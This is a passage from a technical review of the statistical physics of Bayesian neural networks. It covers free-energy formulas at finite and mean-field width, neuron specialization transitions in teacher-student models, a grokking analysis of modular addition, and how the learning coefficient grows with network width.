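$$F_n\approx\min_{q_1,\dots,q_\ell}\Big\{\frac H2\sum_{j=1}^\ell(q_j-1-\log q_j)+F_{\rm GP}\big(q_1\cdots q_\ell\,\Theta_\ell\big)\Big\},$$

where $\Theta_\ell$ is the infinite-width kernel of the deep network and $F_{\rm GP}$ is the Gaussian process free energy. Again, both terms grow in proportion to $n$. The minimization is exact for a model that satisfies the ansatz, but whether the formula describes a real nonlinear network is an empirical question.

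They first checked the assumption without any labels, by measuring how often random networks have a kernel scale far from 1. These rare cases matter because at $H=200$ each factor has a prior standard deviation of only 0.1, while the data can shift it by much more. For networks with error-function activations, the measured probabilities were far from Gaussian and close to the Wishart prediction. The discrepancies were larger with ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero, and grew with depth.

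### Sampling tests

For the main test, Baglioni and colleagues trained networks with 200 neurons per layer to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. They used the error function as the activation function, a prior weight variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, and varied the number of training examples and layers. With five hidden layers, the connections between hidden layers alone contain 160,000 weights. They sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics and a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method, and measured errors on 1,000 test images.

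To score the theory, they calculated the fraction of the difference between real and infinitely wide networks that it explains. This $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the infinite-width theory:

| Task and activation | $R^2$, training loss | $R^2$, test error |
|:---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, error function | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 (cars and planes), error function | 0.982 | 0.955 |
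| Average of three datasets, error function | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Average of three datasets, ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

A high score is easier to get when the infinite-width prediction is very poor, so the absolute errors matter too. On FashionMNIST, a ten-class clothing dataset, the predicted test error was within 5% of the sampled value with 250 neurons per layer and 500 examples. With cross-entropy loss, going from one to five layers raised the same networks' training accuracy from 93% to over 99% and lowered their test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%, and the theory predicted both changes.

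The accuracy declines when both $\ell$ and $n/H$ are large. On random Gaussian inputs with $n/H=2.5$, the predictions are very good for one hidden layer but gradually worsen as layers are added. A related theorem may explain why. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) reduces Bayes-optimal networks in the teacher-student setting to linear models, one layer at a time. According to Baglioni and colleagues, each layer adds to the error bound, which is of order $\ell/\sqrt H$. They expect errors to accumulate over layers in the same way on general data, but have not proved it.

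The second deviation is a sudden drop in training and test errors at six layers, where the theory predicts a smooth curve. It occurs in ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with $n/H=2.5$ and a noise variance of 0.01. The drop becomes sharper as $n$ and $H$ grow together, so it is not an effect of small size. The sampler first settles on a plateau that agrees with the theory, then later moves to a state with lower error. With some sampling methods, the plateau lasts for millions of steps. Four samplers gave consistent results, and none of the observed runs returned to the plateau.

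Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable. If the later state is the true equilibrium, it contributes more to the evidence than the plateau does, and the formula overestimates the free energy there. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains the transition. Because of the transition, a sampling run can appear to have converged when it has not, even in tests that seem to confirm the theory.

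### How much feature learning this limit allows

Multiplying a kernel by a single number does not change its eigenvectors or the relative sizes of its eigenvalues. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes this rescaling as changing how strongly the model regularizes each eigenvector. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) conclude that rescaling is a main mechanism of feature learning in fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and that it limits how well these networks can generalize. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) argues that rescaling is not enough for deep nonlinear networks, and calculates how each layer's full $n\times n$ kernel adapts to the labels.

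Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "kernel" for two different matrices. In the linear network with one hidden layer and no noise, the kernel that determines the predictions is $Q^*K$. The average empirical kernel of the hidden layer under the posterior is

$$\Big(1-\frac1H\Big)K+\frac{yy^\top}{HQ^*}.$$

Fitting the labels adds the second term. It changes each entry by only about $1/H$, but it can change the eigenvalue in the direction of $y$ by an amount of order one, because $|y|^2$ is proportional to $n$. So the hidden layer learns the labels' direction, even though the predictions follow from a rescaled kernel. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also notes that kernel adaptation in linear networks reduces to an effective rescaling for the mean output.

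Baglioni and colleagues find a similar pattern in a nonlinear network with four hidden layers and a smaller readout scale, which makes the hidden layers change more. (*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) studies the kernels that result from this scaling at infinite width.) The last layer's empirical kernel clearly separated cars from planes. The rescaled kernel has no such structure but still predicted the test error well. Almost all of the improvement over the standard scaling came from a smaller posterior variance, not from a better mean.

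This shows that visible structure in the hidden layers is not, on its own, evidence that rescaling has failed. Adaptation could still be stronger on other tasks, and rescaling does fail at the abrupt transition at six layers. Baglioni and colleagues propose the rescaled kernel as the baseline for future claims about feature learning, because the infinite-width kernel is too easy to outperform.

Even in this limit, the theory for convolutional networks replaces the single scale with a matrix that reweights different parts of the image, so finite width also changes the mean prediction. In the experiments, this theory reproduced much of the shift on individual images for two-class tasks but overestimated many of the shifts for ten-class tasks. For fully connected networks, the paper suggests that richer adaptation requires $n$ to grow faster than $H$, perhaps as fast as the number of weights.

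## Two-layer networks with about as many parameters as examples

If the input dimension $d$ and the width $H$ grow in proportion and $n$ grows like $dH$, the number of samples per parameter, $\alpha=n/dH$, stays finite. A nonlinear network can then do more than rescale a fixed kernel. According to *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel methods are optimal for learning a random network when $n$ is proportional to $d$, but neural networks outperform them once $n$ is of order $d^2$. The paper left the theory for $n$ of order $d^2$ open, and later work solved it for quadratic activations and found an approximate formula for general ones.

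The setting is a teacher-student model with Gaussian inputs. Teacher and student both compute

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt H}\sum_{i=1}^H v_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $T$, and the student is Bayes-optimal. There are only $H$ readout weights $v_i$, so to leading order it makes no difference whether the student knows them. Taking them as known leaves $p=dH$ parameters.

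### Quadratic activations

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, take $\sigma(z)=z^2$ with equal readouts. Up to normalization, the output is then

$$\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^H\frac{(w_i\cdot x)^2}{d}=\frac{x^\top Sx}{d},\qquad S=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^H w_iw_i^\top .$$

This is quadratic in the weights but linear in the matrix $S$, so the problem becomes a generalized linear model whose unknown is $S$. It differs from the earlier model in two ways. First, the input is the matrix $xx^\top$. Its entries depend on each other, but its inner product with a typical $S$ is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian. Second, the entries of $S$ depend on each other under the prior, so the free energy of denoising a whole matrix replaces that of estimating a single weight. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*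 proves the resulting formula when the outputs include some Gaussian noise and $H/d$ tends to a limit other than 1.

Without noise, and for $H\le d$, the student learns the function perfectly once $\alpha$ exceeds $1-H/2d$. This threshold is 0.75 examples per parameter when there are half as many hidden units as inputs. The student needs one example for each of the roughly $dH-H^2/2$ directions that change $S$, the same count as in matrix denoising. With noisy labels, $\lambda$ is again half the number of these directions, so the noiseless threshold is at $n=2\lambda$.

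If $H/d$ is small, the error divided by its value without data stays at 1 until $\alpha=\frac12$, then falls gradually as $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, reaching zero at the threshold $\alpha=1$.

Maillard and colleagues also give an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, which alternates between message passing and shrinking the eigenvalues of an estimate of $S$. It reaches the Bayes-optimal error at every size ratio they examined. Gradient descent on noiseless data ended with about twice that error, but averaging its predictions over many random initializations brought it close to optimal. Exact posterior draws behave the same way, because a draw and the teacher scatter equally around the posterior mean. Gradient descent therefore seems to sample from the networks that fit the data exactly in this setting, although nobody has proved it.

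### Beyond quadratic terms

In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier and colleagues expand a general activation $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution. They write $\sigma(z)=\sum_\ell\mu_\ell\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)/\ell!$, with coefficients $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_0=0$. The network's output is then a sum of terms of increasing degree in $x$.

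The linear term depends on the weights only through the vector $\sum_iv_iw_i$, which has $d$ entries, so the student learns it completely when $n$ is of order $d^2$. The quadratic term depends on the matrix $\sum_iv_iw_iw_i^\top$, which has about $d^2/2$ distinct entries, and the student can learn it in part. The cubic term involves a tensor with about $d^3/6$ distinct entries, far more than the number of examples. The student can learn this term and the higher ones only by finding the individual vectors $w_i$. Until it does, these terms act like extra label noise.

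Two kinds of order parameter describe what the student has learned. One is the overlap $R$ between the student's and teacher's quadratic matrices. The other is the overlap $q_v$ between a student neuron with readout $v$ and the matching teacher neuron. If the readouts have mean square 1, the excess test error of the posterior mean is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\mu_2^2}2\,(R_{\max}-R)+g(1)-\mathbb E_v\big[v^2g(q_v)\big],\qquad g(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell,$$

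where $R_{\max}$ is the value of $R$ for perfect recovery of the matrix.

The free energy has three parts. The first is the log loss on the labels, which depends on the overlaps only through $\epsilon$. The second is the penalty for aligning neurons, in the same single-weight form as in the replica formula for the perceptron. The third is the penalty for a given $R$, which comes from matrix denoising. The last two interact, because a student whose neurons match the teacher's already contains some information about the quadratic matrix. Barbier and colleagues account for this by starting the denoising problem from a nonzero signal strength, chosen to reproduce the matrix overlap that the aligned neurons imply.

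That step is an approximation that replaces the true distribution of the quadratic matrices, given the neuron overlaps, with a simpler one that has the same average overlap. In an earlier version from January 2025, Barbier and colleagues calculated separate free energies for aligned and unaligned students and placed the transition where the two energies cross. The later formula covers both cases and keeps correlations between matrix entries that the earlier one ignored.

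### Specialization

With few samples per parameter, all the neuron overlaps are zero. The student learns the linear term and part of the quadratic term without identifying any teacher neuron. Binary and Gaussian inner weights give the same error, as in the universal phase of matrix denoising.

With more data, student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, which physicists call specialization. A teacher neuron with a larger readout affects the labels more, so student neurons align with it first. With readouts of $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$ in equal numbers, the stronger half specializes at one threshold and the weaker half at a later one. For the activation $\tanh(2z)$, $H=d/2$ and $T=0.1$, the second threshold is near $\alpha=10$, and crossing it lowers the error only slightly. Gaussian readouts produce a continuous sequence of such transitions.

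For ReLU networks with $H=d/2$ and $T=0.0001$, the formula puts the first transition at 0.44 samples per parameter with equal readouts, 0.24 with readouts of random sign, and 0.04 with Gaussian readouts.

Purely quadratic networks with Gaussian weights never specialize, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the output nor the prior. Binary weights break this symmetry, as does any term in the activation beyond the quadratic one.

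### Accuracy of the formula

Barbier and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Gaussian weights and with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for binary weights. When chains started at the teacher's weights, their error closely matched the predicted error of the specialized solution for ReLU, tanh and several polynomial activations. The measured overlaps for each readout value also agreed with the theory.

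Because the chain starts at the teacher, this tests the specialized solution's properties but not whether that solution dominates the posterior. The chain can stay at the specialized solution even when the unaligned solution has more posterior mass. The location of the transition therefore depends on the calculated free energies.

The formula has not been proved, and Barbier and colleagues do not expect it to be exact. In the one case with a proof, quadratic activations and Gaussian weights, the numerical solution predicts aligned neurons when $H$ is below about $d$, which the rotation symmetry rules out. The predicted free energy is still within about 1% of the correct value, and numerical error may explain the difference. In some other runs, the matrix overlap also settled about 1% away from the prediction.

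*Statistical physics of deep learning*, an October 2025 paper from the same group, conjectures that the formula is exact for two-layer networks when $\mu_2=0$, as it is for tanh, and gives a partial proof. The quadratic term is then absent, and the approximate matrix calculation is not needed.

The theory also worked for some realistic inputs. In one test, the inputs were MNIST digits reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, while a random tanh network still generated the labels. The predictions matched the sampled error except when there were few examples. The theory leaves out the few very large eigenvalues of the digits' covariance, which may explain the discrepancy.

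### The difficulty of finding the teacher's neurons

Algorithms that start from random weights usually stop at the unaligned solution. With binary weights and equal or random-sign readouts, Metropolis–Hastings sampling found the specialized solution only when it started near the teacher. GAMP-RIE, extended to general activations, treats the higher terms as noise and so cannot find the specialized solution. For Gaussian weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the optimizer Adam quickly plateaued at an error that the unaligned solution predicts, and took much longer to leave the plateau as $d$ increased.

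To measure this, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students with Adam at $\alpha=10$ and $T=0.0001$, well past the transition. They recorded how many updates the student needed to improve on the unaligned solution, choosing the best batch size for each $d$. With equal readouts, an exponential in $d$ fitted these times much better than a power law ($\chi^2$ of 5.6 versus 32.3 at the strictest error threshold). Random-sign readouts gave the same conclusion, but the results for Gaussian readouts were inconclusive. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed the same pattern. These fits cover a limited range of dimensions and do not rule out a faster algorithm.

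The student's error falls when it is wider than the teacher. For a ReLU teacher with 100 hidden units, a student of the same width trained with Adam stopped at twice the error of the unaligned posterior mean. A student with 500 hidden units reached about 1.2 times the posterior mean's error, as did averaging five posterior draws. Wider students approached the unaligned posterior mean but did not reach the specialized solution.

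### Several hidden layers

*Statistical physics of deep learning* extends the calculation to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the activation must have $\mu_2=0$. With three or more, it must also have $\mu_1=0$, which excludes all the usual activations.

With two hidden layers, the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either factor, so this product needs its own order parameter. In the equations, the second layer can specialize only if the first layer has. In simulations with 200 inputs, 100 units in each hidden layer and a tanh activation, the layers specialized in this order when the readouts were Gaussian. With equal readouts, the student instead began to learn the second layer and the product matrix together, in a sharp transition near 3.7 samples per parameter. In the restricted class with three or more hidden layers, all layers specialize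 at the same threshold.

### The learning coefficient across the transition

For a tanh network of fixed size with nonzero readouts, almost every teacher is identifiable up to symmetries such as reordering the neurons. The model is then regular near each copy of the teacher, so $\lambda=p/2$ on both sides of the specialization transition.

The case $\mu_2=0$ is simple enough to calculate the scale-dependent coefficient. With Gaussian weights and equal readouts, the formula for the complexity term reduces to

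$$\frac{\mathbb E[F_n-nL_n(w^0)]}p\;\longrightarrow\;\min_{0\le q<1}\Big\{\frac\alpha2\log\Big(1+\frac{g(1)-g(q)}T\Big)-\frac12\big[q+\log(1-q)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the log loss from not knowing the higher-degree terms, and the second is the cost of aligning the neurons. As in ridge regression, the slope is $\lambda(n)=\frac n2\log(1+\epsilon/T)$. For $\sigma(z)=\tanh(2z)$ and $T=0.1$, solving the formula numerically gives:

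| $\alpha$ | Excess test error | Complexity term / $p$ | $\lambda(n)/p$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Just below 3.52 | 0.103 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Just above 3.52 | 0.055 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1.49 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0 | grows like $\frac12\log\alpha$ | 0.50 |

Before the transition, the posterior is spread over weights that reproduce the linear term but have no neuron in common with the teacher. Each new example adds the same excess loss, so $\lambda(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$ and passes $p/2$. Watanabe's coefficient cannot exceed $p/2$ when the prior is positive, so no singularity of the model can explain such a large $\lambda(n)$. After the transition, the posterior concentrates near the teacher and $\lambda(n)$ falls toward $p/2$ from above.

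With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, the model has 20,000 parameters. At 70,000 examples, just before the transition, $\lambda(n)$ is about 24,800 and $\lambda$ is 10,000. The complexity term is also about 24,800 nats, while $\lambda\log n$ is about 112,000. The fixed-size theory therefore gives too small a slope and too large a complexity term.

The formula may also explain why algorithms get stuck. For small $q$, alignment adds about $q^2/4$ to the free energy, while the improvement in fit lowers it only by a term of order $q^3$. A slight alignment therefore raises the free energy overall, so $q=0$ remains a local minimum however large $\alpha$ is.

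In the ReLU experiment with Adam at $\alpha=10$, the exact posterior has a predicted excess error of 0.000011, which corresponds to an excess log loss of 0.053 nats per example. The fixed-size rate $\lambda/n$ with $\lambda=p/2$ gives 0.050 nats. The unaligned solution has an excess error of 0.012, about a thousand times that of the exact posterior, and a posterior confined to it would have an excess log loss of 2.4 nats per example.

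## Free energy of wide two-layer networks in the mean-field limit

In the previous section, the input dimension grew with the width. If the input dimension stays fixed, each neuron has a fixed number of weights, and a wide network is a large sample of points in a low-dimensional space, one per neuron. To leading order, its free energy then depends only on how those points are distributed.

### The output as an average over neurons

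Write the network as

$$f(x)=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^H h(x;\theta_i),\qquad h(x;\theta)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x),$$

where $\theta_i=(a_i,w_i)$ holds the $k$ weights of neuron $i$, so $p=kH$. Each neuron has the same independent prior density $\varphi$. The networks in the last two sections divided the sum by $\sqrt H$, which gives random networks outputs of order one and leads to the Gaussian process limit as $H$ grows. Dividing by $H$ makes random outputs shrink like $1/\sqrt H$, so the neurons have to shift collectively to fit labels of order one. This is the mean-field scaling. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, name it after Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen, who studied two-layer networks this way in 2018.

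The output depends on the weights only through the distribution $\mu$ of the neurons, since $f_\mu(x)=\int h(x;\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)$. Let $f_0$ be the true function and let the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1. The population excess loss is then

$$K(\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big(f_\mu(x)-f_0(x)\big)^2 .$$

### A minimum over distributions

Let $\mu_H$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/H$ on each neuron. Apart from sampling noise, the posterior over all the neurons is proportional to $e^{-nK(\mu_H)}\prod_i\varphi(\theta_i)$. To calculate its normalizing constant, one needs the prior probability of each possible $\mu_H$. Sanov's theorem states that $H$ independent draws from $\varphi$ look like draws from $\mu$ with probability about $e^{-H\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)}$, where $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)=\int\mu\log(\mu/\varphi)$ is the relative entropy. The evidence adds up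 $e^{-nK(\mu)-H\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)}$ over all distributions, and for large $H$ the largest term dominates:

$$\frac{F_n-nL_n(f_0)}{H}\;\longrightarrow\;\min_\mu\Big\{\frac{K(\mu)}t+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)\Big\},\qquad t=\frac Hn .$$

Multiplying the braces by $t$ gives the entropic free energy $K(\mu)+t\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)$, in which $t$ acts as a temperature. An ordinary posterior on $n$ examples therefore has temperature $H/n$, and the limit is natural when $n$ grows in proportion to $H$. Sampling noise then changes the free energy by order $\sqrt n$, which is negligible compared with $H$. If the noise variance is $T$ instead of 1, the temperature is $HT/n$. With $n$ and $T$ fixed, the temperature goes to infinity with the width, and the distribution of neurons stays at the prior. Fitting a fixed dataset at infinite width therefore requires lowering the noise variance in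 proportion to $1/H$.

At a fixed temperature, the network has $kt$ parameters per sample. For example, a network with 100 weights per neuron and $t=1$ has 100 parameters per sample. At leading order, its free energy is $H$ times a constant, with no $\log n$ term.

### The self-consistency equation

The loss is not convex in the weights, but it is convex in $\mu$, because $f_\mu$ is linear in $\mu$ and the squared error is convex. Relative entropy is strictly convex, so the minimizer $\mu^*$ is unique. Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu$ to zero gives

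$$\mu^*(\theta)\;\propto\;\varphi(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{\frac1t\,\mathbb E_x\big[(f_0(x)-f_{\mu^*}(x))\,h(x;\theta)\big]\Big\}.$$

A neuron is more probable if its output correlates with the whole network's remaining error. That error depends on $\mu^*$, so one has to solve for both together. Deeper networks lose the convexity, and for them Vaintrob and Hänni allow for a mixture of several self-consistent solutions.

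In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren illustrate the equation with a wide network that has two inputs and a bounded activation function. They froze the trained network and independently trained 2,048 new neurons against it. The new neurons formed the same cloverleaf pattern in weight space as the original ones, and a network built from them had a very similar loss to the original network. When the frozen network was unsuitable, the new neurons did not reproduce its pattern.

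### One network with two targets

A small example has an exact solution. Let the network have one input of mean square 1, and let each neuron use the same weight on the way in and on the way out, so that

$$f(x)=x\cdot\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^Hw_i^2 .$$

The weights have standard normal priors and the true function is $cx$. The loss depends only on the mean square $q$ of the weights. Among all distributions with mean square $q$, the Gaussian has the smallest relative entropy to the prior, $\frac12(q-1-\log q)$. The free energy per neuron is therefore

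$$\min_{q>0}\Big\{\frac{(q-c)^2}{2t}+\frac12\,(q-1-\log q)\Big\}.$$

The model has $H$ parameters. If $c=0$, the loss is proportional to $|w|^4$ and the learning coefficient is $\lambda=H/4$. If $c>0$, every weight vector on a sphere is optimal. Only the direction perpendicular to the sphere affects the loss, so $\lambda=\frac12$ at any width.

The table gives the complexity term and its slope for $H=1{,}000$, without sampling noise and with the leading finite-width correction included:

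| $n$ | Complexity, $c=0$ | $\lambda(n)$, $c=0$ | Complexity, $c=2$ | $\lambda(n)$, $c=2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 42 | 36 | 41 | 32.7 |
| 1,000 | 222 | 125 | 127 | 24.6 |
| 10,000 | 605 | 200 | 153 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 1,110 | 233 | 156 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,662 | 244 | 158 | 0.5 |
| Limit of $\lambda(n)$ | | 250 | | 0.5 |

At $n=1{,}000$, $\lambda\log n$ is 1,727 nats for the zero target, almost eight times too large, and 3.5 nats for $c=2$, 37 times too small. Most of the free energy of learning $2x$ comes from raising the mean square of 1,000 weights from 1 to nearly 2, which is very unlikely under the prior. In Watanabe's expansion, this contribution is part of the constant term. It tends to $\frac H2(1-\log2)$, or 153 nats, and $\frac12\log n$ reaches that size only when $n$ is about $10^{133}$.

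The free energy per neuron, $\frac12(1-\log2)\approx0.153$, is irrational, whereas $\lambda$ is always rational. The two are compatible because the free energy per neuron multiplies $H$, while $\lambda$ multiplies $\log n$. For most networks, the free energy per neuron is an integral over $\mu^*$ that can only be evaluated numerically. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* bases an objection to $\lambda$ on this fact.

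### The low-temperature limit

Lowering $t$ corresponds to adding data at a fixed width. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, as $t$ goes to zero, the entropic free energy converges to the loss alone, in a sense suited to minimization problems. If some distribution with finite relative entropy fits the target exactly, as for $c=2$, the free energy per neuron tends to a constant. But if only distributions concentrated on points or surfaces fit it, as for $c=0$, the relative entropy grows without bound.

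The same paper bounds this growth by smoothing. Adding Gaussian noise of width $r$ to every neuron makes the relative entropy at most $k\log(1/r)$ plus a constant. If $h$ is smooth in the weights, the noise changes the network's output by only about $r^2$, since its first-order effect averages out, and so it adds about $r^4$ to the loss. Choosing $r=t^{1/4}$ gives

$$F_n-nL_n(f_0)\;\le\;\frac p4\log\frac nH+O(H)$$

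to leading order in $H$, for any target that some distribution of neurons fits exactly. The coefficient is half of BIC's. The zero target reaches this bound, with $k=1$ and $\lambda=p/4$.

A logarithm with coefficient $\lambda$ can therefore reappear in the leading term as $t$ becomes small if $\lambda$ is proportional to the width, but only in the finite-width correction if $\lambda$ stays bounded.

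Vaintrob and Hänni obtain a similar logarithm for networks with several hidden layers. They build a wide network by copying each neuron of a small teacher network of width $W$ many times. Keeping a copy's weights within $\rho$ of their targets adds about $\log(1/\rho)$ nats to the free energy for each constrained coordinate. In a hidden layer, only $W$ combinations of a neuron's $H$ incoming weights need constraining, and the rest can stay at the prior. The total therefore grows like $H$, even though the network has about $H^2$ weights.

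### Finite width and noisy gradient descent

For squared error, the finite-width correction has a simple bound. Minus the log evidence is the minimum, over all joint distributions of the $H$ neurons, of $n$ times the average loss plus the relative entropy to the prior. Drawing the neurons independently from $\mu^*$ gives an upper bound, and convexity gives a lower one. Without sampling noise,

$$0\;\le\;\big(F_n-nL_n(f_0)\big)-H\min_\mu\{\cdots\}\;\le\;\frac n{2H}\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{Var}_{\mu^*}\big[h(x;\theta)\big].$$

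At a fixed temperature, the total error is of order one, or $1/H$ per neuron. In the example with $c=2$ and $n=H=1{,}000$, the bound is 3.2 nats and the actual correction is 1.0. The exact correction is close to $\frac12\log(1+2q^2/t)$, which becomes $\frac12\log n$ plus a constant as $n$ grows, giving $\lambda=\frac12$.

Noisy gradient descent, or Langevin dynamics, can reach this minimum. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) assumes that each neuron's distribution, given all the others, satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant that does not depend on the width. Under this assumption, noisy gradient descent lowers the free energy at a rate at least proportional to the gap between the free energy and its minimum, up to an error of order $1/H$ per neuron. This bound gives little information about training time at low temperature, because the log-Sobolev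 constant can shrink exponentially in $1/t$.

*Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) concerns the learned function rather than the free energy. It defines the reduced entropy of a target as the negative log prior probability, per neuron, of reaching a given test error. With two layers, this is the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\varphi)$ among distributions that are accurate enough. For inputs made of $\pm1$ bits, fixed depth, bounded activations and a posterior temperature suited to the task, the paper proves that three conditions on a family of targets are equivalent: an infinitely wide network can learn them from polynomially many examples, a network of polynomial width and weight size can compute them, and their reduced entropy is polynomial in the number of input bits. The Gaussian process limit, in contrast, needs more than polynomially many examples for some parities,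 which are products of input bits. The exponents in the paper's bounds grow with depth, and it describes the result for deep networks as being of only theoretical interest.

According to the same article, bounded activations rule out solutions in which a single neuron produces a large share of the output. With ReLU neurons and Gaussian priors, one neuron whose readout and input weights are each about $\sqrt H$ changes the output by an amount of order one. The prior penalty for these weights is about $H$ nats, the same order as the penalty for shifting all the neurons together, so minimizing over $\mu$ may miss the solution with the smallest penalty.

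*A simple mean field model of feature learning* treats neurons as independent and compares the predictions with Langevin samples from ReLU networks of moderate width (512) trained on a parity of a few input bits. The theory predicted roughly when learning would begin, but greatly underestimated how fast the test error fell afterwards. In the sampled networks, a few neurons aligned strongly with the relevant inputs, while most stayed near the prior. Making the prior variance of each input's weights adjustable in the theory brought its predictions close to the samples.

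### Learning modular addition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply a mean-field calculation to addition modulo a prime $M$. The network receives two numbers $j$ and $l$ and has one output for each possible answer. Each neuron computes $(u_j+v_l)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are its weights for the two numbers, and multiplies the result by a separate readout weight for each answer.

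An average of independent neurons can compute $j+l$ modulo $M$. Suppose each neuron squares $u_j+v_l$, where $u_j=\cos(2\pi kj/M+\alpha)$, $v_l=\cos(2\pi kl/M+\beta)$ and $k$ is now a frequency, and its readout for answer $c$ is $\cos(2\pi kc/M+\alpha+\beta)$. The square contains the product $u_jv_l$, which includes a multiple of $\cos(2\pi k(j+l)/M+\alpha+\beta)$. Averaging the neurons' outputs over random phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leaves only a multiple of $\cos(2\pi k(j+l-c)/M)$, which is largest at the correct answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU neurons, with the probability of a correct prediction tending to 1 as the width grows.

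Rubin and colleagues derive the waves from the self-consistency equation instead of assuming them. They integrate out the readouts and use symmetry to treat each frequency separately. Let $\Phi$ be a neuron's squared amplitude at one frequency, which is the same for $u$ and $v$ at the minima. Minus the log density is then

$$M\Big[\Phi-g\,\Phi^2+\frac\gamma3\Phi^3\Big],\qquad g=\frac{2sM^2}{H^2}\,\frac{b^2}{T^2},$$

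where $s$ is the prior variance of a readout and $b$ is the fraction of the target that the average network has not yet learned. The last term is an extra weight penalty. Without it, the $\Phi^2$ term would overwhelm the Gaussian prior and the density would have no finite integral. Self-consistency requires $b=T/(T+\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the network's average kernel in the direction of the target.

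For $M=401$, $H=1{,}000$, $s=0.002$ and $\gamma=0.0001$, the only important minimum at high noise is $\Phi=0$. As $T$ falls, a second minimum near $\Phi=173$ drops to the same level. The function $g$ depends on $b/T=1/(T+\Lambda)$, so the two minima are level when $T+\Lambda=0.236$. Rubin and colleagues place the start of the transition at $T\approx0.227$ for this value of $M$. Below this temperature, some neurons carry waves and others stay near zero, in proportions that keep $T+\Lambda$ almost constant. The average output changes continuously because the problem is convex. They calculate that this mixed phase ends at $T\approx0.175$, with about 70% of the target still unlearned.

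The end point is doubtful. The kernel's definition gives $\Lambda$ a factor of $4M^2$, about 640,000, which Rubin and colleagues include in $g$ but omit from their equation for $\Lambda$. Restoring the factor hardly changes the start of the transition, because $\Lambda$ is still close to zero there. But a tiny share of the neurons can then keep $T+\Lambda$ at 0.236. At width 1,000, the theory would give fewer than 0.006 wave-carrying neurons per frequency at any noise level. The mixed phase would never end, and an average over so few neurons would not be reliable.

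Dmitry and Lauren describe the modular addition theory as verified by experiment to extremely high precision, but Rubin and colleagues report no sampling experiment for this task. They note only that the predicted waves and their free phases match the weights that Andrey Gromov found in trained networks. Their calculation also uses all $M^2$ pairs of numbers as training data, so it does not predict how many pairs a network needs to generalize.

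They did test the method by sampling on a different task, whose target is a linear function of one direction in the input plus a cubic correction. The networks had 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples, or about 35 parameters per example. The theory predicts that neurons start to align with the target direction when the noise variance falls to 0.18. In an ensemble of 200 networks trained with Langevin dynamics, the cubic part of the output began to grow near that value, and the change became sharper as they scaled up the network and the dataset. The distribution of the neurons' overlaps with the target direction also moved closer to the prediction. They estimate that a Gaussian process would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

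## How the learning coefficient grows with network width

If λ stayed small as a network widened, the number of parameters would hardly affect the leading term of the free energy. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, suggests reading 2λ as an effective number of parameters. In that paper's models, a parameter that changes the log-likelihood to first order counts as one, and a parameter whose effect starts only at order $j$ counts as $1/j$. Redundant hidden units can therefore add much less to λ than their number of weights suggests. The size of this reduction depends strongly on the number of inputs and outputs.

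### One input and one output

The simplest case is a network of $H$ tanh units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{h=1}^H a_h\tanh(b_hx),$$

that learns the zero function. The labels are pure noise, so every unit is redundant. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, quotes the exact value, which Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe had derived in 2005:

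$$\lambda=\frac{H+q^2+q}{4q+2},\qquad q=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor .$$

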